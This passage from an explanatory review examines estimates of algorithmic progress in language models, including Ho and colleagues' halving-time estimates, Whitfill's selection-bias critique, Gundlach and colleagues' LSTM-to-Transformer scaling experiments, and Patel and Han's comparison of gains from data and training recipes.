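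On a log scale, a 9.6-fold gain is 23% of the total 22,000-fold gain, or about two years of progress at the average rate. The preprint's estimate was 7.2, and both values are far below the 61-fold saving in Hernandez and Brown's translation example. The tests may understate the Transformer's gain because the team did not adjust for how much text each model had available, and Transformers use long stretches of earlier text better than recurrent networks do. Some formulas also gave much larger gains, and experiments that compare the designs directly, covered in the next section, show that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute.

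Ho and colleagues calculated the gain from Chinchilla scaling separately instead of estimating it from the 231 models. Before 2022, developers followed a scaling law by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which favoured large models trained on relatively little text. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should use the same compute to train smaller models on more text. For each compute budget, Ho and colleagues calculated the best loss achievable under Kaplan's law and then the compute needed to reach it under Hoffmann's. The compute needed fell by a factor of 1.25 for a model on the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6 for one on the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

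These values are much lower than the preprint's 1.75 and 4. Epoch AI used the preprint's values in its summary of the study, which credited Chinchilla scaling with 8 to 16 months of progress. With compute requirements halving every 7.5 months, the revised savings equal only about two and a half to five months of progress.

### Why the interval widened

The preprint's abstract gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The abstract of the conference version, from the same year, gives Ho and colleagues' 90% interval as 2 to 22 months. A 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% one from the same data, so the change looks even larger than the numbers suggest. But the two abstracts quote different estimates, as the full results show:

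| Version | Preferred formula (months) | Formulas combined (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 95% interval | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) |
| Conference version, 95% interval | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |
| Conference version, 90% interval | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |

The interval in the preprint's abstract came from the preferred formula, while the interval in the later abstract came from the combined estimate. The combined estimate was already very uncertain in the preprint, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

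Two other changes had smaller effects. The team rechecked the data and corrected errors, which shortened the preferred formula's halving time from 8.4 to 6.1 months. The conference version also uses each formula only once when combining the estimates, so it better reflects the disagreement between formulas. The preprint pooled the ten versions with the best predictions, which could include the same formula several times with different penalties.

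Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI lists the estimate as 3 times a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64 times, and attributes the wider interval to updated data. This appears to be the conference result in other units, since a halving every 22 months is a gain of 1.5 times a year and a halving every two months is a gain of 64 times a year. The conference abstract gives the same range as a 90% interval. The team was sceptical of the fast end but reported it for transparency.

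### Compute and time rose together

All these intervals assume that the formula can separate the effect of compute from the effect of time, although compute grew over time. If every model from 2015 had used 10¹⁸ FLOP and every model from 2020 had used 10²¹, it would be impossible to tell from a fit how much of the later models' lower loss came from compute and how much from better methods.

Models published in the same year differ widely in size and training data, and the fit uses these differences to estimate the exponents α and β. If these estimates are too low, the fit attributes too little progress to scaling and too much to better methods, which are assigned the remainder.

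The estimates of α and β are reliable only if models from the same year differ in scale but not systematically in the quality of their methods. Whitfill (2025) argued in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is unlikely. Some laboratories have better methods than others, and laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

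### How hidden differences between laboratories bias the estimate

Whitfill simplified the formula by assuming a very large model and no floor, so that only the data term remains. He then added a quantity ε for the hidden quality of a laboratory's methods. It is positive when a laboratory gets more out of its data than the average for that year. The logarithm of the loss is then

ln L = ln B − β ln D − bt − βε

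The study's formula has no ε, so the effect of ε shows up in the estimates of other terms, a problem called omitted-variable bias. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the estimated effect of data includes some of the effect of their methods. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low. If those laboratories use less data, the errors reverse and the estimated rate is too high.

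The size of the bias depends on three quantities. Let g = b/β be the true yearly growth of effective data, and let s be the yearly growth of ln D. Let k be the covariance of ln D with ε, divided by the variance of ln D around its trend over time. With many models, Whitfill's results simplify to

estimated β = β(1 + k)

estimated b = b − βsk

estimated rate = (g − sk)/(1 + k)

The estimated rate is correct when k is zero, too low when k is positive, and too high when k is between −1 and zero. The variance around the trend is in the denominator of k, so a given amount of selection biases the estimate more when dataset size and time are closely correlated.

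The sign of k is uncertain. A company with large datasets may also have skilled engineers and better methods, which would make k positive. But a company with better methods may need less data to release a leading model, which would make k negative. In Whitfill's example, Anthropic might beat xAI with a modest dataset and then have little reason to collect more.

Whitfill ran a simulation to see how large the bias could be, using the real dataset sizes and publication years from the study. He set true progress at 45% a year (g = 0.45), about half of what the study had found, and generated artificial losses with different correlations between dataset size and hidden quality. Estimated progress was only 16.5% a year with a correlation of 0.5, but 93% with a correlation of −0.5. In the second case, a true halving time of 18 months would look like nine months, close to the published estimate.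 These results depend on how much laboratories differ in hidden quality, which Whitfill had to assume.

### Exponents of 0.37 and 0.04

Experiments can be used to look for the bias, because models of different sizes trained with the same method have no hidden differences in quality. Whitfill gives the experimental value of β as about 0.37 and the value in Ho and colleagues' preprint as about 0.04. The rate of progress is b/β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 divides the rate by about nine. The compute requirement would then halve about every six years, and methods would improve by about 13% a year. Whitfill called this a first-pass argument and warned that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

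The factor of nine also depends on which estimates go into it. The 0.37 comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a re-analysis of experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues. They had estimated 0.28, which gives a factor of seven. Using 0.37 with the conference version's exponent of 0.030 gives a factor of 12.

Selection bias cannot explain the whole gap between the exponents, according to Whitfill's own equations. For β to fall from 0.37 to 0.04, k would have to be about −0.89. The simulation results imply that s is about 0.95, so the datasets grew about 2.6 times a year. With those values, the true b would be negative, and methods would have gotten worse every year. A ninefold overstatement of progress is still possible, but it would require k to be about −0.43 and the true β to be about 0.07. The experimental exponents are not good evidence that this happened.

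Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and offered a different explanation. About 80% of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. In much of that range, the scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann have similar slopes despite very different exponents, so it is hard to tell from the data which exponents are right. In the team's fitted formula, loss falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), close to Kaplan's exponent of 0.048.

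The missing floor probably matters as well. Hoffmann's exponents describe only the part of the loss above 1.69, which falls much faster in percentage terms than the whole loss. In the worked example from the first section, 100 times as much compute lowers the whole loss by 17%, from 2.58 to 2.13, which corresponds to an exponent on compute of about 0.04. The part above the floor halves, from 0.89 to 0.44, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.15. Leaving out the floor therefore lowers the exponent even without selection bias. It also lowers b in the same proportion, so the ratio b/β, and therefore the rate of progress, hardly changes.

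Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because a version of their formula with a floor produced similar exponents. But this test is too weak to rule the explanation out, because the team had trouble getting plausible values for the floor, which came out at about zero for WikiText-103.

In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho accepted the criticism and called Whitfill's note "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The review also credits Whitfill with finding a bug in the study's code that had little effect on the numbers. Ho still thought that progress of several times a year was likely, because other estimates and statements from AI companies also suggested it. But Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate that uses existing models, so several such estimates could share the same bias. He recommended running experiments or finding variation in compute that is unrelated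 to the quality of a laboratory's methods.

Experiments have since raised a separate doubt about the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain, but their experiments with small models explained only a small part of it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, uses their results to argue that the eight-month figure is mostly an artefact, since a single old change of method can save more compute each year just because developers train larger models.

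## From LSTM to Transformer: gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues undid known algorithmic improvements in small language models and found that, together, the improvements had raised efficiency less than tenfold. From published work, they estimate that the improvements they didn't test add another factor of less than ten. At small scale, all these improvements therefore account for less than a 100-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold cut in compute that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies.

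Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the gain appears only in large training runs. It comes mainly from two changes: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and a correction to how developers split compute between model size and data. Both reduce the compute needed by a larger factor as training runs grow. The preprint of November 2025 accounted for a 6,930-fold gain by 2023, and the abstract presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 repeats that number. The revised paper of November 2026 lowers it to 3,360.

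### Undoing the improvements one at a time

An ablation removes or reverts one component of a model to measure what it contributes. The largest gain in the team's ablations came from changing the position of normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing through the network to keep training stable. Early Transformers normalised after each layer's calculation, while modern ones normalise before it. This change reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter adjustments, from the older stochastic gradient descent to AdamW, the modern standard, reduced it by a factor of 1.67. Three schedules for lowering the learning rate differed by less than 5%.

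Two improvements were too hard to test in small models. For mixture-of-experts designs, the team took a gain of up to 2x from earlier studies. For tokenizers, which split text into tokens, it cites a study in which a poor choice raised training costs by 68%, but it leaves tokenizers out of its totals because historical comparisons are scarce.

Multiplying the separate gains overstates their combined effect. The product suggests that the modern Transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured figure is 7.9. The gains may overlap. If two changes both make training more stable, for example, the second has less instability left to remove. The team attributes the gap to a poor fit between old and new parts.

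The size of the shortfall depends on how the team measures it. Comparing fitted scaling curves gives a combined gain of 1.33 for four reverted components. Comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, much closer to the 3.55 that the separate measurements imply, and also lowers the LSTM's disadvantage from 7.9 to 5.9. There is therefore good evidence that the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains, but weaker evidence of how much smaller. In its historical totals, the team shrinks the separate gains to fit the smaller combined figure.

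### How the two designs process text

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) keeps a running summary of the text in its memory, a fixed-length list of numbers. At each token, learned filters called gates control what the network erases from the memory, what it adds and what it uses for the next prediction. Anything the network needs from earlier text has to fit in that memory.

A Transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token in the passage. In a step called attention, it scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and takes an average weighted by those scores. It can therefore draw directly on a word from hundreds of tokens back, which an LSTM would have to preserve through hundreds of updates.

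During training, a Transformer can also process all the tokens of a passage at once, whereas an LSTM has to finish one before it starts the next. This makes Transformers much faster to train on chips designed for parallel work. The compute-equivalent gain counts operations, so it leaves out this advantage.

### The scaling experiment

To see how the gap changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models: an LSTM, an early Transformer with components from around 2017, and a modern Transformer. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. All were trained on the same web text dataset.

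For each family, the team tried eight learning rates at 11 model sizes, using short runs with 5% of the recommended data, and fitted a rule for how the best rate changes with size. In the main runs, each model saw 40 tokens per parameter, twice the number that Chinchilla scaling is usually taken to recommend, so that no run stopped before its most efficient point. The team then took the lowest loss that each family reached at each level of compute and fitted a scaling law with a floor of 1.9:

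L = 1.9 + A × C^(−b)

| Model family | Coefficient A | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Early Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much at a loss of 4.4. When the team extends the curves to the compute developers used in 2017, the gap is about 77-fold. The preprint's figures for the two losses were 6.28 and 26, so the revision slightly strengthens the evidence that the gap widens, even though it lowers the total for 2023.

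The two Transformers have nearly equal exponents, and in a separate experiment the exponent differed little between AdamW and stochastic gradient descent. The team therefore treats the improvements to Transformers since 2017 as scale-independent.

### Why different exponents make the gain grow

The growth of the gap follows from the fitted formula. Suppose the LSTM follows L = E + a₁C^(−b₁) and the Transformer follows L = E + a₂C^(−b₂). If a developer trains the Transformer with compute C, the LSTM reaches the same loss with compute C₁, where

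a₁C₁^(−b₁) = a₂C^(−b₂)

Solving for C₁ and dividing by C gives the Transformer's gain:

C₁/C = (a₁/a₂)^(1/b₁) × C^(b₂/b₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. With the fitted exponents, b₂/b₁ is 0.093/0.067, or 1.39, so the gain grows in proportion to C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute makes the gain 2.4 times larger. If the newer method had the smaller exponent, the gain would shrink as compute grew.

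The formula matches the team's two measurements. On the fitted curve, the modern Transformer needs about 27 times as much compute to reach a loss of 4.4 as to reach 5.3. Since 27^0.39 is about 3.6, a gain of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 should grow to about 28 at 4.4, close to the reported 29.

Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year. At that rate, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year, even if nobody invents anything new. Researchers who attribute all such gains to the passage of time would count this growth as steady algorithmic progress.

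The small difference between the early and modern Transformers' exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, implies a gain that grows in proportion to C^0.045. That gain would nearly double from 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP. Calling these improvements scale-independent is a reasonable approximation, but it could leave out a factor about as large as the one the team allows for mixture of experts.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

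The second scale-dependent change affects how developers divide a compute budget, and it doesn't alter the model's design. Converted to FLOP, Kaplan and colleagues' rule of 2020 for the number of parameters N and tokens D is

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

Under Chinchilla scaling, parameters and data grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced Kaplan's different result to three features of the study: its models were small, the parameters that convert tokens into numbers were left out of its parameter counts, and the warm-up period at the start of training was the same length for every model.

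For a budget of 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 222 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, and the Chinchilla scaling law predicts that this model would have a loss of 2.12. Under the same law, the lowest loss possible with that budget is 2.00, from a model with about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. A developer who chose model size and training data by the Chinchilla law could reach 2.12 with 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, about a seventh as much compute.

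Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for this saving at any budget. It gives the following values:

| Compute (FLOP) | Saving from Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 times |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 times |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 times |
| 10²² | 3.4 times |
| 10²³ | 7.3 times |
| 10²⁴ | 18 times |

Kaplan's rule is almost exactly right near 10¹⁹ FLOP, within the range his team tested. Above that, the saving grows, and at very large budgets it approaches the square root of compute. Because the saving first shrinks and then grows, this isn't a simple change of exponent, unlike the switch to Transformers.

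These values are much higher than those of Ho and colleagues, who estimate a saving of only 1.6 times for a model on the scale of Google's PaLM. The new formula gives well over 10 times at that scale, but it assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-3. The rule would have given a model with about 500 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens. According to the Chinchilla law, a developer could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 3 times less compute. The formula gives 11 times for the same budget, so it probably overstates how much compute developers saved by switching to Chinchilla scaling.

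### The decomposition at 2023 compute

The team divides its total gain for 2023 as follows. The "Kaplan-style Transformer" is the early Transformer, adjusted by formula for the inefficient split of compute.

| Change | Gain | Share of the gain on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Kaplan-style Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Scale-independent improvements | 2.6 times | 12% |

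The product is about 3,390, which matches the published 3,360 apart from rounding. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain on a log scale ((log 352 + log 3.7)/log 3,390). Their share was 89% in the preprint, so it hardly changed when the total was halved. Mixture of experts accounts for a factor of 2 within the remaining 2.6, which leaves a factor of about 1.3 for everything else.

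"2023 compute" here means much less than the largest training runs of that year used because, as Epoch AI points out, the team used a trend line through all notable models. The saving from Chinchilla scaling reaches a factor of 3.7 at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, while OpenAI used about 1,500 times as much compute for GPT-4. At GPT-4's compute, the same fitted curves would give a total gain more than ten times as large. The gain for 2023 therefore depends on the compute level chosen, as well as on the choice of the LSTM as the reference algorithm.

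The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. In the preprint, where the gap was about threefold, Gundlach and colleagues suggested that better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could explain it. The two totals also cover different periods. Ho and colleagues' rate of progress gives 22,000 over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues chose an LSTM design that was available in 2012. If compute requirements had halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, the gain would be about 93,000, or 28 times the new total.

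Part of that difference arises because the team trained the LSTM with AdamW and a modern learning-rate schedule. An LSTM trained entirely with 2012 methods would probably have done worse, so the gain over it would have been larger.

The figure for mixture of experts may also be too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought, cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both, the gain grows with compute. A commenter in *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, argues that the comparisons behind the factor of 2 hide part of the gain. A mixture-of-experts model needs more text for each parameter it uses on a token, so training it on the amount that suits an ordinary model understates its advantage. The commenter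 reads a January 2025 study as showing a 3-fold gain when the model uses one-eighth of its experts at a time, and a 6-fold gain when it uses one thirty-second.

A gain of 7 instead of 2 would raise the total to about 11,800 and the scale-dependent share to about 97%. The revised paper acknowledges that mixture-of-experts gains may depend on scale, but says the improved recipes came after the period it covers.

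### Extending the curves from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁵ FLOP

Most of the 3,360-fold gain comes from extrapolation. The largest gap between the LSTM and the Transformer within the experiments is about 29-fold. To get the figure for 2023, the team extended the Transformer's curve by about five orders of magnitude in compute. They had to extend the LSTM's curve further, because the LSTM needs much more compute to reach the same loss. Matching the 2023 Transformer would take an LSTM about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run, which used about 10¹⁷.

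In the revised paper, the team tested how much its total depends on the difference between the two exponents, 0.026, by making it 25% larger or smaller. When the altered curve still had to pass through the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Changing the exponent while keeping the coefficient A fixed gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million, but these curves no longer fit the experiments, so the first range is more informative. The total depended much less on the assumed floor of 1.9.

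The split between scale-dependent and scale-independent gains is more robust than the total. If the scale-independent improvements stay at a factor of 2.6, scale-dependent changes account for 85% of the log gain when the total is 485x and 91% when it is 35,860x. They would account for most of the gain unless the LSTM's exponent were very close to the Transformer's.

Statistical error is unlikely to hide such a result, since the 95% intervals on the exponents are no wider than ±0.001. Poor tuning of the LSTM is a more serious possibility. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Settings that work better at larger sizes could raise the LSTM's exponent and shrink the extrapolated gain. The team gives the example of stochastic gradient descent, which researchers long considered much worse than Adam for Transformers,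 until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with better settings.

The team took some care to give the LSTM a fair chance. They started from a strong 2017 recipe and removed dropout, a technique that switches off parts of a network at random to prevent overfitting. This lowered the loss of a model with 3.3 million parameters from 6.5 to 5.9. A two-layer version did worse than the single-layer one at every size tested, but nobody knows whether one layer would still be best at a thousand times the size. There is also no independent study to check the LSTM's exponent against in this setting. The Transformer's exponent can be compared with those from a separate study, which used the same tokenizer and similar data and found values between 0.092 and 0.106.

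The short training passages could bias the comparison in either direction. Each passage was 128 tokens long, which limits how much distant text a Transformer can use. But the LSTM learned from connections across only 32 tokens at a time, which may have limited it too.

The two scale-dependent gains also rest on inconsistent exponents. The gain of 352 comes from the team's small models, whose exponents are around 0.09, while the gain of 3.7 uses the Chinchilla law, whose exponent on compute is 0.154. The team attributes this difference to the data and tokenizer. It is more than twice as large as the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents. Using the same data for both designs makes the comparison fair, but the gain could be quite different on other text.

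The team did not test changes in training data or post-training, though either could have improved models a great deal. They note that better data might change the exponents. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, fall outside the study period.

### Ho's and Byrnes's assessments

Anson Ho, whose estimate the paper set out to explain, broadly accepts its main point. In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, written when only the preprint was available, he says the results give considerable support to scale dependence. But he doesn't consider the case a "slam-dunk", because it relies on one paper and a very long extrapolation. The dependence on scale might change with scale, so curves that separate at 10¹⁶ FLOP may not keep separating at 10²³. Gundlach told him the team had been short of compute, which explains the small models.

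Ho also thinks that scale dependence does not explain some recent progress. Capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he considers better data a more likely cause. He adds that the paper's numbers cannot be cleanly compared with earlier estimates, which measure something somewhat different.

Steve Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts more of the paper's account than Ho does. He estimates that all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and Chinchilla scaling, probably amount to less than 10 times, or about 30% a year. His one reservation is that the paper accounts for the eight-month trend too well. It omits several things that should have contributed, such as the techniques that let models handle long passages, so he suspects that minor inaccuracies elsewhere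 make up the difference. One of the paper's authors replied that many of the innovations commenters had listed came after the study's mid-2023 cutoff.

A commenter on Byrnes's post questioned whether Ho and colleagues' method would attribute gains from growing compute to better algorithms. The method's data include many models of different sizes from different years, so if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the fit should show no progress. The commenter conceded, though, that compute and time are too closely correlated for a precise answer.

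The objection is sound in principle, but the form of the fitted formula weakens it. Ho and colleagues' term for the Transformer lowers every model's loss by the same percentage, so the implied gain stays below tenfold and hardly grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply a gain of about 1,300-fold (352 × 3.7) near 10²² FLOP from the LSTM to an early Transformer with a well-divided compute budget. If the Transformer's loss falls faster with compute than the LSTM's, larger Transformers will do better than Ho and colleagues' formula predicts. Because larger Transformers generally came later, at least some of that excess will appear in the formula as an effect of publication date.

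Training LSTMs with, say, 10²⁰ FLOP could settle the disagreement. The team's curves predict that a modern Transformer could match such an LSTM with about 90 times less compute, while the Transformer term in Ho and colleagues' formula predicts a less than tenfold reduction.

### Other evidence that designs can change the exponent

Earlier studies had found that LSTMs and Transformers scale differently. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that Transformers improve faster as parameters are added, because they make better use of long passages. In speech recognition, *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) reports compute scaling exponents of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers. The LSTMs did better at small sizes, but the fitted trends imply that Transformers overtake them as models grow.

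The speech result supports Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the gain grows with compute, but the growth is slower. By the formula above, a ratio of 0.197 to 0.167 makes the gain grow by a factor of 1.5 for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 2.4 in their experiment. Over five orders of magnitude of compute, the gain would grow by a factor of about 8 rather than about 90. Speech is a different task, so the lower figure may not apply to text.

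The disadvantage may also be specific to the older LSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares Transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned recurrent network, and finds that the xLSTM reaches a lower training loss for the same compute. Its advantage grows with the length of the passage. So a design can process text in sequence with a running memory and still scale well. This result doesn't undermine the historical comparison, because developers before 2017 did not have the xLSTM.

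Most researchers have held that design changes within the Transformer family lower the coefficient but don't change the exponent. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues tested this in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), tuning the recipe separately for each design. One design added layers partway through training, on the theory that networks learn simple patterns first and need depth mainly for later, more complex ones. A standard Transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to match it at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10²¹. A smaller change, which rescales the signal between groups of layers and feeds an earlier layer's output back in, gave a 1.25-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, and this gain also grew with compute.

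This is stronger evidence of a changed exponent than the LSTM experiment, because it comes from much larger models. Chen and colleagues also tested their curve on a 7.4-billion-parameter model that used 8 times as much compute as any in the fit, and its loss matched their prediction. But the effect is much weaker. They project a gain of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP, so it grows only about 1.1 times for each tenfold increase in compute.

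*Coupled Scaling* (2026), an overview of when changes to a learning system alter how it scales, gives more examples. Tay and colleagues compared language model designs in matched tests and found that their ranking changed with scale. In neural networks that predict the forces between atoms, building in the right physical symmetries changed the scaling exponents for parameters, data and compute.

Liu and Gore (2026) take the opposite view in *Neural Scaling Universality*, arguing that a few general mechanisms determine the exponents of today's language models, regardless of the details of the design or data. One part of the error is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, because of the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Two other parts are inversely proportional to the network's width and depth, respectively. Together these imply that the loss above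 the floor falls with the sixth root of compute, an exponent of 0.167. Better designs and data would change only the coefficients. Data from the Chinchilla models and two other families fit this pattern well, but this is a fairly lenient test because the exponents were fixed in advance.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) also finds the source of an exponent outside the model's design. It predicts how loss falls as data increases, using only two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The predictions closely matched results from small models in the styles of GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA. Both are Transformers, however, and the theory covers runs limited by data, not by compute.

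Neither theory rules out a difference between LSTMs and Transformers. Liu and Gore's argument about depth concerns Transformer layers in particular, and they allow that other designs could have other exponents. Their view also fits the finding that improvements to the Transformer since 2017 barely changed its exponent, but it casts more doubt on the extrapolation to 10²² FLOP. If the exponent for large, well-trained Transformers is 0.167, then the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured describes only small models, and neither of their curves is reliable at that scale.

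## Old and new model recipes on old and new data

Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better training data from that of better use of the same data, and Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text. Neither study therefore shows how much "algorithmic" progress comes from better data. In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of it does. Patel and Han tested this idea in September 2026 by training old and new kinds of language model on old and new collections of text. At their largest budget, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their models were very small, however, and there is evidence that careful data selection matters less in larger ones.

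### Millidge's argument

Millidge uses "high-quality data" to mean data that resemble the tasks developers want their models to do well, which in practice are often benchmark tasks. His main example is Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 model family. Its design and training setup are almost identical to those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet it performs far better. Millidge credits the data, which include large amounts of synthetic text (text written by other models) on mathematics, code and general knowledge. He also cites Microsoft's Phi models, which improved at a fixed size and compute with the help of synthetic textbooks. Finally, he points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which produce training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as he could tell, most of it came from large AI developers.

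None of this measures the size of the effect. Qwen3's dataset was bigger as well as better, and training a model of a given size on more text takes more compute. The spending suggests that developers find the data valuable, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves them. Millidge said he was arguing from experience in the field, without detailed evidence. He also accepted that the improvement depends on the test. Llama 2 would probably do better than Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

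In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho called this the best argument he knew for the importance of data. But he was not convinced that it works quantitatively, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained on other models' output had also found very fast progress.

As a direct test, Millidge proposed training the 2022 and 2025 model designs on 2022 data and again on 2025 data, using the same compute each time. He expected the data to account for most of the difference.

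### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Patel and Han ran a larger version of this test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (the design, optimiser, starting values and training schedule) and one public text corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb is a much larger selection from the whole web, and its developers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

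The training budgets ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. All the models used GPT-2's tokenizer and the same passage length. For each combination and budget, Patel and Han tried several model sizes to find the best split between parameters and data.

To compare corpora, they scored the finished models on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Comparing loss on one fixed text would have favoured some corpora over others, because a model usually predicts text better when it resembles the text it trained on. This problem doesn't arise within a single corpus, so there they chose the best model size by loss on text held out from training.

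To get a compute multiplier, they plotted score against compute and found where the curve for a newer recipe or corpus first reached the score that the 2019 reference achieved with a given compute budget. The newest corpus, for example, needed about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the reference's score at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year (one standard deviation either side) |
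|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0 times | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) |
| Newer recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) |
| Both together | about 15 times | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) |

The total in the last row is the yearly rate of 1.57 compounded over six years. Patel and Han describe the data gain as 3.24 times the recipe gain, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. On a log scale, data account for 66% of the sum of the two separate gains and recipes for 34%.

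### Scores that add and savings that overlap

Patel and Han concluded that improvements in recipes and in data are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted a formula in which each recipe and each corpus adds a fixed number of points to the score. The formula explained 88% of the variance. The remaining 12% includes noise as well as any interaction between recipes and data, since they trained each combination only once.

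The compute savings are much less independent. If they multiplied, the newest recipe and corpus together would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 × 3.7, or 44, but the joint rate implies a factor of only 15. Both results can be true if, for example, scores rise faster with compute on the newer corpora, because the points that a better recipe adds then correspond to a smaller compute saving there than on OpenWebText.

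Because of the overlap, the split of credit depends on which changes first, the data or the recipe. If each separate gain was measured with the other ingredient at its 2019 version, changing the data first gives a gain of 12.0 and leaves only 1.25 for the recipe. Changing the recipe first gives 3.7 and leaves about 4 for the data. Averaging the two orders on a log scale, as the Shapley value does, gives data 72% of the joint gain and recipes 28%. Data contribute more in either order, but only slightly more if the recipe changes first.

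### Limits of the experiment

The choice of benchmark affected the results. Models trained on the Pile, a corpus of 22 sources including medical papers, patents and parliamentary proceedings, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such sources help little with multiple-choice questions written in ordinary English. They expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because it contains far more text. The recipe from GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, scored below GPT-2's at 10¹⁹ FLOP, although it had a lower loss on held-out educational web pages. Tests of coding or problem-solving might have favoured different corpora.

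The recipe gain is less certain than its error bars suggest. Patel and Han mainly tuned the peak learning rate, and better choices for other settings could have changed the ranking. All the models shared a tokenizer, so the experiment does not measure gains from better tokenizers, nor does it measure savings in running a finished model. Some newer components are meant for long passages or for keeping very large runs stable, so they had little chance to help here. These omissions partly explain why the joint rate of 1.57 a year is so far below Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 3.

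The experiment's data leaves out synthetic text, material written by paid experts and most new sources. Most of the corpora are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers can keep improving the selection for a while, but the archive contains a limited amount of good text.

### Filtering in larger models

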